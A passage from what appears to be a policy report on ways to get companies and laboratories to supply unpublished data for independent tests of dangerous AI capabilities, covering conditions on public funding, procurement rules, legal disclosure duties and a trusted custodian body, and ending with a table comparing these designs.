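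### Conditions on public money

A government can require contributions from organisations that seek its funding. Research funders could ask grant-holders in hazardous fields to set aside a few results for an evaluator before publishing them. OpenAI's Bio-Probe needed only 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so a major funder could supply a new test every year while asking very little of each laboratory. This would not give evaluators access to drug companies' private archives.

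DNA synthesis offers a precedent for a less direct condition. *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* (Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby, 2025) describes a federal framework that told publicly funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. The government used its influence over customers to change what suppliers did. Hopkins et al. add that American suppliers that screen are also market leaders, though that may be because large companies can most easily afford to screen.

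A government could use the same approach when it buys AI. It could refuse to buy any model unless an independent evaluator had tested it with realistic, unpublished material from outside the AI company. AI companies would then have to make sure such tests existed, probably by paying for them through a fund. This would give data holders customers for their material without placing any new duty on them.

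Agencies could also use their contracts with security vendors to require data from each one, such as ten anonymised records of break-ins a year. Large vendors would probably accept and charge a little more, but smaller ones might stop bidding. Every vendor would still need permission from the customers whose systems were attacked.

### A legal duty to contribute

No major AI law or proposal appears to oblige data holders to contribute to these evaluations. The EU's AI Act lets the AI Office monitor and test general-purpose models and order their providers to reduce risks, according to the tender text in lrvalstybe.lt's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. These powers apply to model providers. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and only AI developers sign it.

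Three major proposals on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The main duties it describes fall on AI developers. A new regulator might need data holders' help to run its tests, but it would have to request that help because it couldn't require it.

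Compulsory disclosure is common in other fields. US chemical law lets the Environmental Protection Agency order manufacturers to hand over unpublished health and safety studies on listed chemicals, though the law excludes medicines. Drug companies must give the FDA animal toxicity results before they test a drug in people. Congress could let the FDA run AI models on those results inside its own systems, so companies would not have to prepare anything new. The results would not cover many molecules that companies abandoned early, including some of the most poisonous.

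Companies might sue. In the *Monsanto* case, the Supreme Court also held that if the government had promised to keep data secret, disclosing it later could entitle the owner to compensation. A test that published only a score would be easier to defend than one that revealed the data.

A reluctant company would also probably hand over its least useful data. Suppose a law requires a drug company with 10,000 toxicity results to supply 320. If the company chooses them, it can pick molecules so similar to published ones that any model could guess the answers, and the test would measure how well models know the literature.

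The evaluator could instead choose results at random from a list of code numbers. It might draw 400 and let the company remove up to 80 that are commercially sensitive. But if only 5% of the molecules are very toxic, the draw will contain about 20 of them, and the company could remove every one. It would be better to sort the results into bands by toxicity and limit removals in each band.

The law can force data holders to hand over files, but it can't make their scientists share know-how, such as why an experiment failed or why a proposed test is unrealistic. Data holders have shared this know-how more willingly than anything else, and some might stop if the government began to compel their other contributions. A legal duty should therefore cover only standardised records that evaluators can't get any other way.

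### A custodian that commissions tests

Most of these designs would work better if one trusted body managed them. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) recommended that the US government set up a public-private forum where government, industry and biosecurity experts could share information. It also proposed a standard set of tests for the most dangerous biological capabilities, which the government or a third party would offer to all developers. Developers would then not have to invent their own tests, and whoever ran the tests could update them for everyone at once.

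Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby later argued that the government's AI institute should be the hub for such tests. They report that AI companies consistently say it would help if the government told them which biological risks to worry about most.

A forum can exchange advice without holding anybody's records. A custodian would go further, and might work like this:

1. It decides which dangerous skills evaluators can't measure with public material.
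2. It approaches several data holders with the same contract and the same fee.
3. Its staff interview specialists, or draw a random sample of results.
4. It keeps the material in a secure enclave, or leaves it with the owner and sends the model there.
5. It tests new models from every developer, publishes whether each has crossed a threshold, and gives the details only to people who have to manage the risk.
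6. It tells each contributor how useful the material was.

The custodian would still need some public material. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points to ProteinGym, a public collection that includes 217 datasets on how mutations affect proteins. The developers of ESM3, a model for designing proteins, had already used some of this data to show that removing viral data from training made the model worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins. A custodian could begin with tests like this one and approach companies only about what those tests don't cover.

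Paying for contributions would not have to be very expensive. Ten contributions at $0.8 million each would cost $8 million, somewhat less than the European AI Office's whole tender, although staff and security would add to that.

Thurnherr and colleagues think government bodies suit tests that need classified information, tight security or independence from AI companies. The drawbacks are cost and the risk of discouraging independent evaluators. The UK is already paying £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement, according to Find a Tender, and the centre could host a custodian. The alternative is a non-profit. Companies might confide in one more readily than in a government that also regulates them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might be the best home for Glasswing's work in the medium term.

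Either kind of custodian would be an attractive target for thieves if it stored many companies' hazardous data in one place, which is a good reason to leave as much data as possible with its owners. A custodian could also close and leave hundreds of dangerous measurements with nobody responsible for them, a more serious problem than Meridian's closure, which only moved a grant fund to a new manager. The contract should specify who would receive the data if the custodian closed, or require the custodian to delete it.

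### How the designs compare

| Design | Barriers it addresses | Data holders it suits | Evidence that it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and grants | Cost of preparing material, and lack of reward | Universities, specialist laboratories, and drug companies with old results | Good for buying expert work, but none for buying private archives |
| Prizes | Lack of reward | Individuals and small firms | Limited: AISI has offered them, but mainly for programming work |
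| Access to stronger models | Lack of reward | Security vendors and biology laboratories | Weak: organisations want access, but current schemes don't ask for test data |
| Results for contributors only | Free riding | Security vendors and large buyers of AI | Mixed: threat-intelligence sharing supports it, but Glasswing soon relaxed its secrecy |
| Conditions on public money | Free riding, and lack of reward | Universities and government contractors | Moderate, from DNA screening |
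| A legal duty | Free riding | Companies with standardised safety records | Good for collecting studies, but none for AI tests |
| A custodian | Competitors' access to data, hazards, and repeated legal work | Drug companies, and groups of competitors | Good from pharmaceutical consortia, though for less hazardous uses |
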